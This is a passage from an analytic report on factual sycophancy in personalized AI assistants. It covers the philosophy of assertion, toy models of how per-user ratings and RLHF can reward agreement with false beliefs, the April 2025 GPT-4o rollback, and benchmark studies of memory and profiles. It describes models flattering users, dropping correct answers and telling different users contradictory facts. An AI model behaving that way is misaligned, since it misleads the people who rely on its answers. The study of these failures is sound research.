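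*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how steeply a model's expressed confidence in a fixed claim rises with the confidence implied by the user's question. A slope of zero means the user's confidence makes no difference, and a negative slope means the model's confidence falls as the user's rises. By Bayes' rule, the right slope would be slightly above zero for the herb and far above zero for the ringing, so a developer shouldn't aim for zero everywhere.

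Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a statement endorsing a wrong answer and varied who made it. Experts, reference works and lookup tools swayed the models more than users did, and a source swayed them more when the prompt gave it a better track record. Both patterns resemble sensible updating, but the models also followed a user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's, which is hard to justify.

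The model's answers differed little between prompts where the user would see the answer and prompts where only a private grader would. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy comes mostly from giving a claim too much weight and less from seeking approval. However, both versions of the prompt stated that only correctness counted, which may have reduced any effect of the audience.

They also compared how often models adopted a user's suggestion with how often they adopted the same suggestion from a credible source. Half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21 percent of the time when it came from the user and 27 percent when it came from the credible source, so it hardly distinguished between the two. The rates for Sonnet 5 were 78 and 98 percent. Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 only if the comparison is limited to users' suggestions.

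Prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered both rates. In two small open models with billions of weights, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that contributed to agreement with users. The models' general abilities barely changed, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. A developer who tracks only agreement with false statements could therefore make an assistant harder to correct without noticing. How often assistants agree with false beliefs depends heavily on the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an average of 63.7 percent across seven model families.

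### Why everyone should get the same facts

Many users would probably like an assistant that shares their view of the facts, so the rule needs a justification. The argument for it starts from the premise that assertion aims at truth. To assert something is to claim that it is true, but philosophers disagree about what entitles a speaker to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposed norms. Depending on the norm, the claim must be true, or the speaker must know it, have justification for it, or believe it.

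If an assistant asserts *p* to one user and *not-p* to another, the two claims can't both be true, so it can't know both. It could believe both only by believing a contradiction. The same evidence can't justify both, but the two conversations may contain different evidence, and Bayes' rule also allows different conclusions in that case.

Some philosophers reject such norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, one view is that truth makes an assertion successful but isn't a condition for being allowed to make it. An assistant that gave two users contradictory answers would still fail with at least one of them. On another view, speakers may assert what they like but must defend or retract it when challenged. If the two users compared answers and challenged the assistant, it would have to retract at least one. Herman Cappelen denies that assertion is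 a distinct kind of act, and anyone who agrees would have to base the consistency rule on something else, such as a general duty not to mislead.

Evans and colleagues prefer to require that an AI assistant be truthful, meaning that its statements are true, rather than only honest, meaning that it asserts nothing it doesn't believe. This is partly because it is unclear what an AI system believes. They also worry that a system under pressure to say false things could come to believe them, perhaps only for as long as it needed to. An assistant that adopted each user's beliefs in turn would be honest even when it repeated a user's mistakes, but it would not be truthful.

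Definitions of lying raise the same difficulty. Marsili (*You don't say!*, 2017) defines a lie as an insincere assertion and argues that the liar need not intend to deceive, but this definition still requires a speaker who can be sincere. For AI systems, Evans and colleagues define a lie as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth. An assistant that learned to agree with users because agreement earned higher ratings might lie in this sense without intending anything.

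"Truthful AI" mainly proposes a standard against "negligent falsehoods," statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. One way to establish negligence is to compare the statement with other systems' answers in a similar situation. With a personalized assistant, it can be even simpler to compare its answers to different users. If it answers a trusting parent's question about a vaccine correctly, it could evidently have given a suspicious parent the same answer.

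The second premise is that users rely on what the assistant asserts. People learn most of their history, science and politics from others, and David Hume called reasoning from testimony "necessary to human life," as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*. Some philosophers think that a speaker who tells you something also gives you an assurance, a guarantee or an invitation to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports Jennifer Lackey's objection that it is unclear what the assurance adds once such a theory also requires the speaker to be reliable.

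An assistant that changes its factual claims to suit each user fails its users in two ways. It assures one user of something it denies to another, and its claims are unreliable. If it would agree with a user equally often whether the user's claim were true or false, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule. The user learns nothing about whether the claim is true but will probably feel more certain of it.

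Personalization also makes falsehoods harder to catch. Everyone who reads an article sees the same words, so a knowledgeable reader can spot an error on behalf of the others. Evans and colleagues warn that a conversational system could deceive the people who know least about a topic and tell the truth to those who would notice a lie.

The third premise is that people need shared facts to deal with one another. Suppose two separated parents must decide together whether to vaccinate their daughter, and each consults the same assistant. If it tells one that the vaccine is safe and the other that it is dangerous, they will start with conflicting beliefs about the risk, and each may cite the assistant as their authority. If it gives both the same answer, they can still disagree about who should decide or how much risk to accept, but they are discussing the same risk. Evans and colleagues hope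 that truthful systems could also act as trusted third parties in negotiations.

This premise applies to fewer facts than the other two. Two strangers can hold opposite beliefs about how the pyramids were built and never need to agree. The premise matters most for facts that people act on together. The damage to whole societies that lack such facts is a larger question. For private matters, the argument depends mainly on truth and reliance.

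### When the assistant or its sources are wrong

Matching factual claims to each user's beliefs doesn't reduce the number of errors, even though an assistant that tells everyone the same thing will sometimes give them all the same wrong answer. Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure of a claim, its confidence is well founded, and half its users accept the claim. If it tells everyone the claim is true, each user has a 90 percent chance of getting the right answer. If it agrees with each user, exactly half of them will get the wrong answer, whether or not the claim is true. Agreeing with users also doesn't expose them to different views that might reveal a shared mistake, since they only get their own views back.

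A better response to fallibility is to be open about uncertainty with everyone. Evans and colleagues would consider it negligent to state flatly that high minimum wages don't reduce employment, because informed people reasonably disagree, but they would accept a hedged version that mentions the disagreement. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. If new evidence shows that an answer was wrong, the assistant should change it for all users, including those who liked the old one.

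The objection about official sources is more serious. Some users distrust health agencies or governments because those institutions have misled people before, and to them "the same facts for everyone" may sound like "the official facts for everyone." Evans and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that political interests could capture whatever body judges AI truthfulness and that its early mistakes could persist as precedents. They suggest not tying judgments too closely to precedent and allowing systems to propose alternative views.

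The consistency rule, however, doesn't require anyone to trust an agency. Suppose a claim is as likely as not to be true, and an agency announces that it is true. If the agency would make this announcement 95 percent of the time when the claim was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false, confidence should rise to 83 percent. If the agency has a history of cover-ups and would announce the same thing 80 percent of the time when the claim was false, confidence should rise only to 54 percent. That history is a reason to discount the agency in every conversation, including those with users who trust it. The user's distrust matters through the reasons behind it, and those reasons are equally good for everyone. (Which experts deserve trust on a given question is often itself in dispute.)

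### When the user asks for agreement

A user may also ask the assistant to agree with a claim. Someone preparing for a debate may want it to argue that vaccines are dangerous, and someone nervous about an interview may want to hear that she is certain to get the job. If the user knows that the assistant is saying this because they asked, it is playing a role more than making a factual claim, and it breaks neither part of the rule.

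Some requests for agreement work only if the user forgets making them. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about white lies, such as praise for a bad haircut, which stop comforting people once they come with a caveat. A user who switches on "always agree with me" in January and asks about a lump in March may believe the reassurance. Evans and colleagues suggest that a system with exceptions to truthfulness might at least be truthful about when it says false things. Under that rule, the assistant would have to answer truthfully whenever the user asked whether it really thinks the lump is harmless. That protects a user who thinks to ask, but in a case like this the assistant should probably stop agreeing without waiting for the question.

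The user may also share the answer. If a relative gets a screenshot in which the assistant calls the vaccine dangerous, they can't see that the user asked the assistant to agree. The assistant can reduce the risk of misleading others by saying in the answer itself that it is arguing one side on request.

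## How learning from one user's ratings can change factual answers

An assistant can also learn to agree with a user who never asked it to. Users who give a thumbs up to an answer that repeats their own mistake are probably trying to reward accuracy, because the answer looks accurate to them, but the rating still favors the mistake. A personalized reward model trained on many such ratings from one user may learn to score some false answers above true ones for that user.

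### A toy model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user scores an answer by adding 0.6 if it is true, perhaps because true answers tend to have better sources, and 1.0 if it agrees with what the user already believes. A user who believes that the measles vaccine causes autism then gives 0.6 to the true answer (that it doesn't) and 1.0 to the false one. A user who knows that it doesn't gives 1.6 to the true answer and 0 to the false one.

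RLHF's usual formula for turning scores into choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the gap between the two scores. For the mistaken user, the false answer leads by 0.4, so

$$P(\text{prefers the false answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4}} \approx 60\%$$

The well-informed user prefers the true answer about 83 percent of the time.

Suppose instead that only half of all users hold the false belief. The average score is then 1.1 for the true answer and 0.5 for the false one. Each answer agrees with half the users, so the rewards for agreement cancel and only the reward for truth separates the two. A reward model is trained on choices rather than scores, so one fitted to everyone's choices together would put the true answer ahead by about 0.48 instead of 0.6, but the order is the same. A reward model fitted only to the mistaken user's choices ranks the false answer first, because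 for that user only the false answer earns the reward for agreement.

Users' ratings also cancel out when they disagree about style, so a shared model can end up pleasing nobody. Personalization solves this by keeping each user's preferences, but it keeps a preference for answers that repeat a false belief as readily as a preference for short replies.

Averaging ratings across users also keeps the true answer ranked first only while enough users know it. If 80 percent hold the false belief, the two answers tie at 0.8, and with a larger majority the shared model ranks the false answer first for everybody. Personalization would then help the minority who know the true answer, because they would still get it.

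A modest lead in the scores can become a large one in the trained assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of training that changes the probability of each answer y according to its score r(y):

$$P_{\text{after}}(y) \propto P_{\text{before}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number β sets how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose the assistant gives the false answer 10 percent of the time before training, and β is 5. Training on the mistaken user's scores raises this to 45 percent, while training on the average scores lowers it to about half a percent. A developer could instead skip the training, generate 16 answers and show the user the one with the highest score. The mistaken user would then get the false answer 81 percent of the time, because at least one of the 16 is usually false.

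The effect depends heavily on how often the assistant gave the false answer before training. If it did so only 0.1 percent of the time, the same training would raise the rate to 0.7 percent. An assistant that almost always answers a factual question correctly is therefore hard to corrupt in this way, at least with moderate training.

### When a shared model learns to agree

The toy model assumes that everyone rates answers to the same neutral question, but real users mostly rate answers to their own questions, which often reveal what they think. Almost everyone who asks why doctors hide the link between vaccines and autism believes that there is one, so nearly all the ratings of the answers come from people who hold that false belief. People who believe the opposite ask different questions, and may also rate agreement highly. A shared reward model can then learn to give higher scores to answers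 that agree with whoever is asking, even if users are evenly split on every issue.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers than when someone else does. They don't test this, but researchers already suspected that human ratings contribute to sycophancy. In early measurements, including those by Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022, sycophancy tended to increase with model size. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often dropped a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" They also found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

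Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia looked for the same tendency in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring reply from larger sets increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as their theory predicts.

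Human raters seem to favor agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judge answers as if they had written the requests, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three.

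Much of the preference for agreement was also appropriate. In the first two collections, for example, it was about 14 points for valid factual claims. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn simply that agreement is good, whether or not the claim is valid. The differences between the collections are loosely consistent with the conjecture about people rating answers to their own questions, although the collections also differ in their subjects and instructions.

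### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

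OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

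Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no dedicated test. The company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that asks users whether they like an assistant has the same weakness as the thumbs-up data, because users won't mark down mistakes they can't see.

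OpenAI combined the ratings and released one version to everyone, so this was not personalized training in the toy model's sense. The episode shows that combining many users' ratings doesn't reliably remove the tendency to agree with the user, perhaps because users were rating replies to their own messages. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

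According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI kept using the data and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which people tire of, but less with false beliefs that users never discover are wrong.

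OpenAI also planned more personalization. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, it argued that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. It planned to offer several default personalities and let users give feedback that would directly influence their conversations. A choice of personalities need only change the assistant's style, but the effect of live feedback depends on what it is allowed to change. If a thumbs down can make the assistant drop a correct claim for one user, sycophancy returns for individual users, and a company that monitors averages is less likely to notice.

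### A shared score for content, a personal score for style

A developer could try to keep the benefits of personalization by splitting the score of an answer y for user u into two parts:

$$r_u(y) = c(y) + s_u(y)$$

The first part, c, scores the content and is the same for everyone. The second, s, varies by user and should depend only on style. In the toy model, c would be 1.1 for the true answer and 0.5 for the false one. If both answers have the same style, s adds the same amount to each, so the true answer scores 0.6 higher for every user.

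Existing personalized reward models don't guarantee this split. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* recommends far more shared parameters than personal ones, but a single personal weight on a feature that tracks agreement would recreate the problem. The split has to limit what the personal part can respond to, which is harder than limiting its size.

A personal score can favor a false answer even if it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose a parent likes reassurance, and two answers describe a child's fever. The honest answer mentions the rare seizures and gets 1.1 for content and 0.2 for reassurance, a total of 1.3. The other promises that the child will be fine by morning and gets 0.5 for content and 1.0 for reassurance, so it ranks higher with a total of 1.5. Reassurance is partly a matter of tone, but the easiest way to be more reassuring is often to leave out the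 bad news. The warmth experiments found a similar link between tone and accuracy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such leaks can arise when a language model does the scoring. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness guide rewarded replies that "validate their views," and the social harmony guide rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." A developer who had asked only for a kinder assistant would also have been rewarding agreement.

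The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with guides that either emphasized or suppressed each of 20 values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test replies, against 36.9 percent for those trained to suppress them. The gap had grown from about a third of a percentage point after 10 steps, and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it. So the experiment shows that training a model to express certain values can make it more sycophantic, but not how common this is.

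To make the split safer, a developer can train the personal part only on pairs of answers that make the same claims, so that a user's preference for reassurance can't teach it to favor answers with missing warnings. The developer can also cap how much the personal part adds to an answer's score. If style can never add more than 0.5, it can't overturn a lead of 0.6 on content. But many factual errors are small and would lower an answer's score by much less than 0.6, so the cap would have to be very low to stop style from outweighing them all.

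Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing such agreement, theirs changes the trained assistant's behavior the least. Their method needs a program that reliably detects agreement and a way to know during training which beliefs are false. Detecting agreement is difficult because an answer can endorse a belief just by mentioning some things and not others.

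### How much personal preference ratings contain

The danger in the toy model also depends on whether a reward model can learn much about one person from that person's ratings. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their method gives each user a set of weights made of a common part and a personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero shows how much the personal part adds.

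A model fitted to a user's own ratings predicted that user's other choices no better than a model fitted to the ratings of a random other user. This was true on both Community Alignment and PRISM, a collection of ratings from people in 75 countries on questions that involve values. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part of the model changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users with only five ratings, adding a personal part made predictions slightly worse.

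The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposed preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. But they caution that the method could have missed preferences that were weaker or took a different form. They also used only one underlying reward model.

They also found that the published code for a competing method, LoRe, formatted the preferred and rejected answers differently, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. Fixing this and discarding some empty answers reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98 to 59 percent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that personal preferences are always very distinctive. General reward models with no information about a particular user picked the answer that suited that user 70 to 75 percent of the time, because personal wishes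 overlap with ordinary good advice.

These results suggest that reward models personalized with today's public data may have weaker effects than their designers hope, both helpful and harmful. The results are less reassuring about a commercial assistant with years of one person's ratings, especially if that person often repeats the same mistaken belief. A developer could check by training an assistant on one person's ratings and then testing it on facts that person gets wrong.

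### Do profiles and memories make false answers more likely?

Most experiments on personalization give the model information about the user as text, without retraining it. They test whether a model that has already learned to please people agrees more with a user when it has this information. Their results seem to conflict.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that giving models a description of the user had little effect on their factual answers. They gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy. Each question came with a statement that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer. That statement alone lowered accuracy by about 14 to 15 percentage points on average. Adding a description of the user, including age, education and personality, brought the loss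 to about 15 to 16 points. Most models accepted the wrong answer about as often with the description as without it. On the law questions, Mistral Small 3.2 accepted it less often with the description (57 percent of the time instead of 68).

Results from OP-Bench, the test by Hu and colleagues, suggest otherwise. With memory attached, GPT-4o-mini's resistance to false statements fell by about half. Among the other models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62 on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3-32B fell from 92 to between 52 and 60.

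The most likely explanation is that the two experiments gave the models different kinds of information. Kelley and Riedl assembled their personas from random traits. Learning that a user is a retired, extraverted graduate doesn't help a model predict which legal answer the user wants to hear, and the model could already infer that from the user's statement. Hu and colleagues drew on long conversations and wrote each false statement to fit the user's profile, so the memories could make the statement seem more plausible or more important to the user.

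An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues supports this explanation. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from a particular invented person, and tried them with different profiles. The 7-point rise in inappropriate agreement came from the right person's profile, while somebody else's made little difference. (The messages included moral claims and users' opinions of their own work, so the figure isn't a measure of factual errors alone.)

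The format of the answer may matter too. Kelley and Riedl's models had to reply with a single letter, but in an ordinary reply a model can soften a correction or leave it out without stating anything false. A grader of whole replies may count this as agreement.

The effect also depends on where the profile appears. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long conversation about science and mathematics between the profile and the question, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context. Memory systems that insert personal details next to each new question are therefore likely to have a larger effect.

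Such systems also bring up personal details that are irrelevant to the question. Hu and colleagues found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. The memory systems returned entries even when the question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The benchmark's overall score fell by 26 to 61 percent with memory, but about three quarters of the test measures irrelevant or repetitive replies rather than false statements. On false statements alone, the simplest memory system was often about as harmful as the elaborate ones.

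Memory can make an assistant less reliable about the user's own past. Hu and colleagues asked models about invented events that resembled real entries in the models' memory. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these false memories fell from 68 without memory to between 22 and 27 with it. A model can easily confuse an invented event with a similar one in its memory, but without any record of the user it has little basis for confirming the event.

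### Real users and requests for advice

Tests with invented profiles don't show how much an assistant would learn from ordinary use. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics from coursework to recipes. The researchers then gave five models either the full conversations or short memory profiles drawn from them and tested how the models' answers changed.

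One test measured agreement sycophancy, or excessive approval of the user. The models answered ten requests for advice adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the person behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without context, and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

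| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The large effect of memory profiles may not come from the memories alone, because the prompt that supplied them also told the model to personalize its answer. Some models became more approving after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, with increases of 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found instead that long impersonal text slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, and neither experiment shows why the results differ.

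Kelley and Riedl used cases from the same forum and found no such shift in blame. A judge model compared replies written with and without a persona, and picked the personalized one as more validating 64 percent of the time. It picked the personalized reply as placing more responsibility on the user 50 percent of the time, as expected by chance. Their personas again consisted of random traits, and they didn't tell the models how to use them, whereas Jain and colleagues used details from real conversations and told the models to personalize. Showing which difference mattered more would require an experiment that varied the user details and the instruction separately.

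Jain and colleagues also tested perspective sycophancy, in which the model presents a subject from the user's point of view without necessarily endorsing it. They asked two models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe a student's views very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to those views, on a four-point scale, than when it couldn't infer them. This kind of sycophancy apparently depends on inferring the user's views, while general approval does not.

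### Advisers, debating partners and newer models

The assistant's role may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Kelley and Riedl scored affective and epistemic alignment separately. When models gave personal advice, the judge found the personalized reply more validating in 66 percent of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27 percent. This suggests that personalization also made the models more willing to question that framing.

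In debates, personalization made models more open to the user's position in about 70 percent of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a model uses personal details to diagnose the user's problem when it acts as an adviser, and to get along with the user when it acts as a peer. This theory is plausible, but the tasks differed in more than the model's role. The debate measure also counted hedging, questions and acknowledgments as openness, so a model could score higher by being polite without giving up its position.

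A longer test addressed this by counting how often a model actually switched sides over ten rounds. Merely knowing the opponent's persona didn't make switching significantly more common. It did become more common when the opponent argued from personal experience, describing family, feelings and what was at stake for them. Anecdotes of this kind are usually weak evidence for a general claim, so an assistant that treats them as strong evidence will change its facts for the users who tell the most affecting stories. (One model, Qwen3 235B, played both sides, and real arguments may go differently.)

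Models also differ widely in how they respond to the same information. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the user's profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Some of the Claude models almost never agreed inappropriately without a profile, so there was little tendency to amplify. A low starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 started at 41 percent in Jain and colleagues' advice test and still showed no significant change. Its developers may have made it less sensitive to personal context without making it less agreeable in general.

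Hu and colleagues tried five ways to filter memories before the model answered, including reminding the model to check whether each memory was relevant and condensing the memories. The most effective methods improved the benchmark score by up to 20 percent, but they often made models worse at recalling facts about the user when an answer required them. No method restored a model to the score it had without memory.

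Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. But this would also withhold details that should change the answer, such as a child's chemotherapy when a parent asks about a vaccine. Jain and colleagues propose comparing an answer with one the model gives without personal context. On a factual question, an assistant could use this comparison to find claims that differ, and keep a changed claim only if something in the user's profile is evidence for it.

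## Questions that mix fact and value

Adapting an assistant's values to the user while keeping its facts the same for everyone requires telling the two apart. This is easy with "Does the measles vaccine cause autism?" but much harder with "Is this farm exploiting its workers?", because words like "exploiting" both describe and judge. The amount of evidence a claim needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be, and people disagree about which sources to believe.

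### Words that describe and judge

Suppose a farm pays its seasonal workers half the local wage, and they accept because nobody else will hire them. Calling this exploitation both describes it (one side gains from the other's weak position) and condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick. "Wrong" and "bad" are thin, because they condemn without describing much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the label comes from Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1985 that thick concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding." For example, whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, and its cruelty is often a reason to stop it.

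Keeping facts the same for every user while letting values vary would be simple if an assistant could always separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of such words. It would tell every user what the farm pays and why the workers accept, and each user could then decide whether to condemn the farm. R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn, and Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka all think the two parts can be separated, at least in principle. Defining "selfish" as "puts oneself first, which is bad" doesn't work, because putting oneself first isn't always selfish. Stephan Burton's definition is roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first," which allows for differences in circumstances. For example, someone who helps herself instead of two other people may not be selfish, but she might be if there were seven.

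Williams and Hilary Putnam thought that the description and the judgment can't be separated. John McDowell gave the best-known argument for this. Imagine an outsider who can't even imagine sharing the sexual morality behind the word "lewd." If some neutral description covered exactly the acts that insiders call lewd, the outsider could learn it and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought that no outsider could do this, because only someone who understands why insiders disapprove can see what the cases have in common.

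Even if McDowell is right, his argument creates less difficulty for an assistant than it seems to, because it is about a general description that would cover every lewd or cruel act. An assistant answering a question about one farm only has to describe that farm, and both sides can accept that it can do so in neutral words.

The assistant still has to choose which details to include. If it reports the wages and hours but omits that the workers had no other offers, its account is true, but a reader couldn't see why anyone would object. Choosing well takes some understanding of the judgment, so the assistant should include the details that each side would cite.

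Removing a judgment from a description can also remove facts. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, tells them to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless they are quoting or citing a source (OpenAI, 2025). Yet its sample answer about Tiananmen Square refers to the "protests and massacre" of 1989 without attributing the word "massacre" to anyone. That seems to break the rule, but "incident" would be a worse description because it leaves out that soldiers killed many people.

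Thick words are often ambiguous as well. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe how a language model can choose one legitimate sense of a contested word without mentioning the others. "Harmful," for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. They call it "normative smuggling" when a model replaces the user's reasons with its own value judgment and presents the result as neutral. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful.

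In the farm case, the assistant could explain that some people call an arrangement exploitation only if it involves force or deception, while others also include taking advantage of someone who has no alternative. It could then tell every user that the farm, as described, meets only the looser definition.

### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even ordinary factual claims depend on values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. The more serious a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence has to be. People should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

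Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child. A scientist who only declares it safe or unsafe will mislead either the doctor or the vet, but both can use the same probability.

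An assistant can do this and also help with the decision. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of frost tonight, and covering the plants takes an hour and prevents all damage. If frost would destroy L hours of work, covering the plants is worth it when

$$0.10 \times L > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } L > 10$$

A user with a few seedlings would lose 5 hours of work to a frost. Her expected loss is half an hour, so she should leave them uncovered. A nursery owner would lose 50 hours, with an expected loss of 5, so he should cover his plants. The assistant rightly gives them opposite advice based on the same probability. It would break the consistency rule for facts if it told the nursery owner that frost was likely and the other user that it wasn't.

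The size of the loss can depend on a person's values as well as their circumstances. Two people with identical seedlings may care about them very differently, and the assistant's advice can reflect that.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 percent is still accepting a hypothesis, that 10 percent is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

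Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), adds that value judgments affect the evidence well before anyone reports a probability. Her main examples are animal studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Researchers have to decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as statistically significant. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook, according to which the usual standards, such as 5 percent, have no "rigid theoretical justification."

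An assistant that reports "no significant effect" therefore passes on somebody's decision about which mistake is worse. How much this matters depends on the user. The nursery owner should cover his plants if the chance of frost is above 2 percent, and the user with seedlings only if it is above 20 percent. If reasonable estimates range from 5 to 15 percent, neither needs to know which estimate is best. But for someone who would lose 12 hours of work, the threshold is about 8 percent, so the choice of estimate determines what they should do. The assistant should tell that user the range of estimates and why they differ.

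Douglas is probably right that no estimate is free of values, but this doesn't justify giving different users different probabilities. An estimate reflects the values of the researchers who produced it, and those values don't change with the user.

Jeffrey also conceded that his picture looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. Few users would want a percentage after every sentence either. An assistant must often answer flatly, and it needs a rule for when it is sure enough to do so. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, provide one. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs L points. Refusing a question that has an answer costs C, because the user must look for help elsewhere. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, it should answer when

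$$p - (1-p)L \ge -C, \quad \text{that is, when } p \ge \frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

With C set at 2, as in the main tests, the model should be at least 50 percent sure when the penalty for a mistake is 5 and at least 94 percent sure when the penalty is 50.

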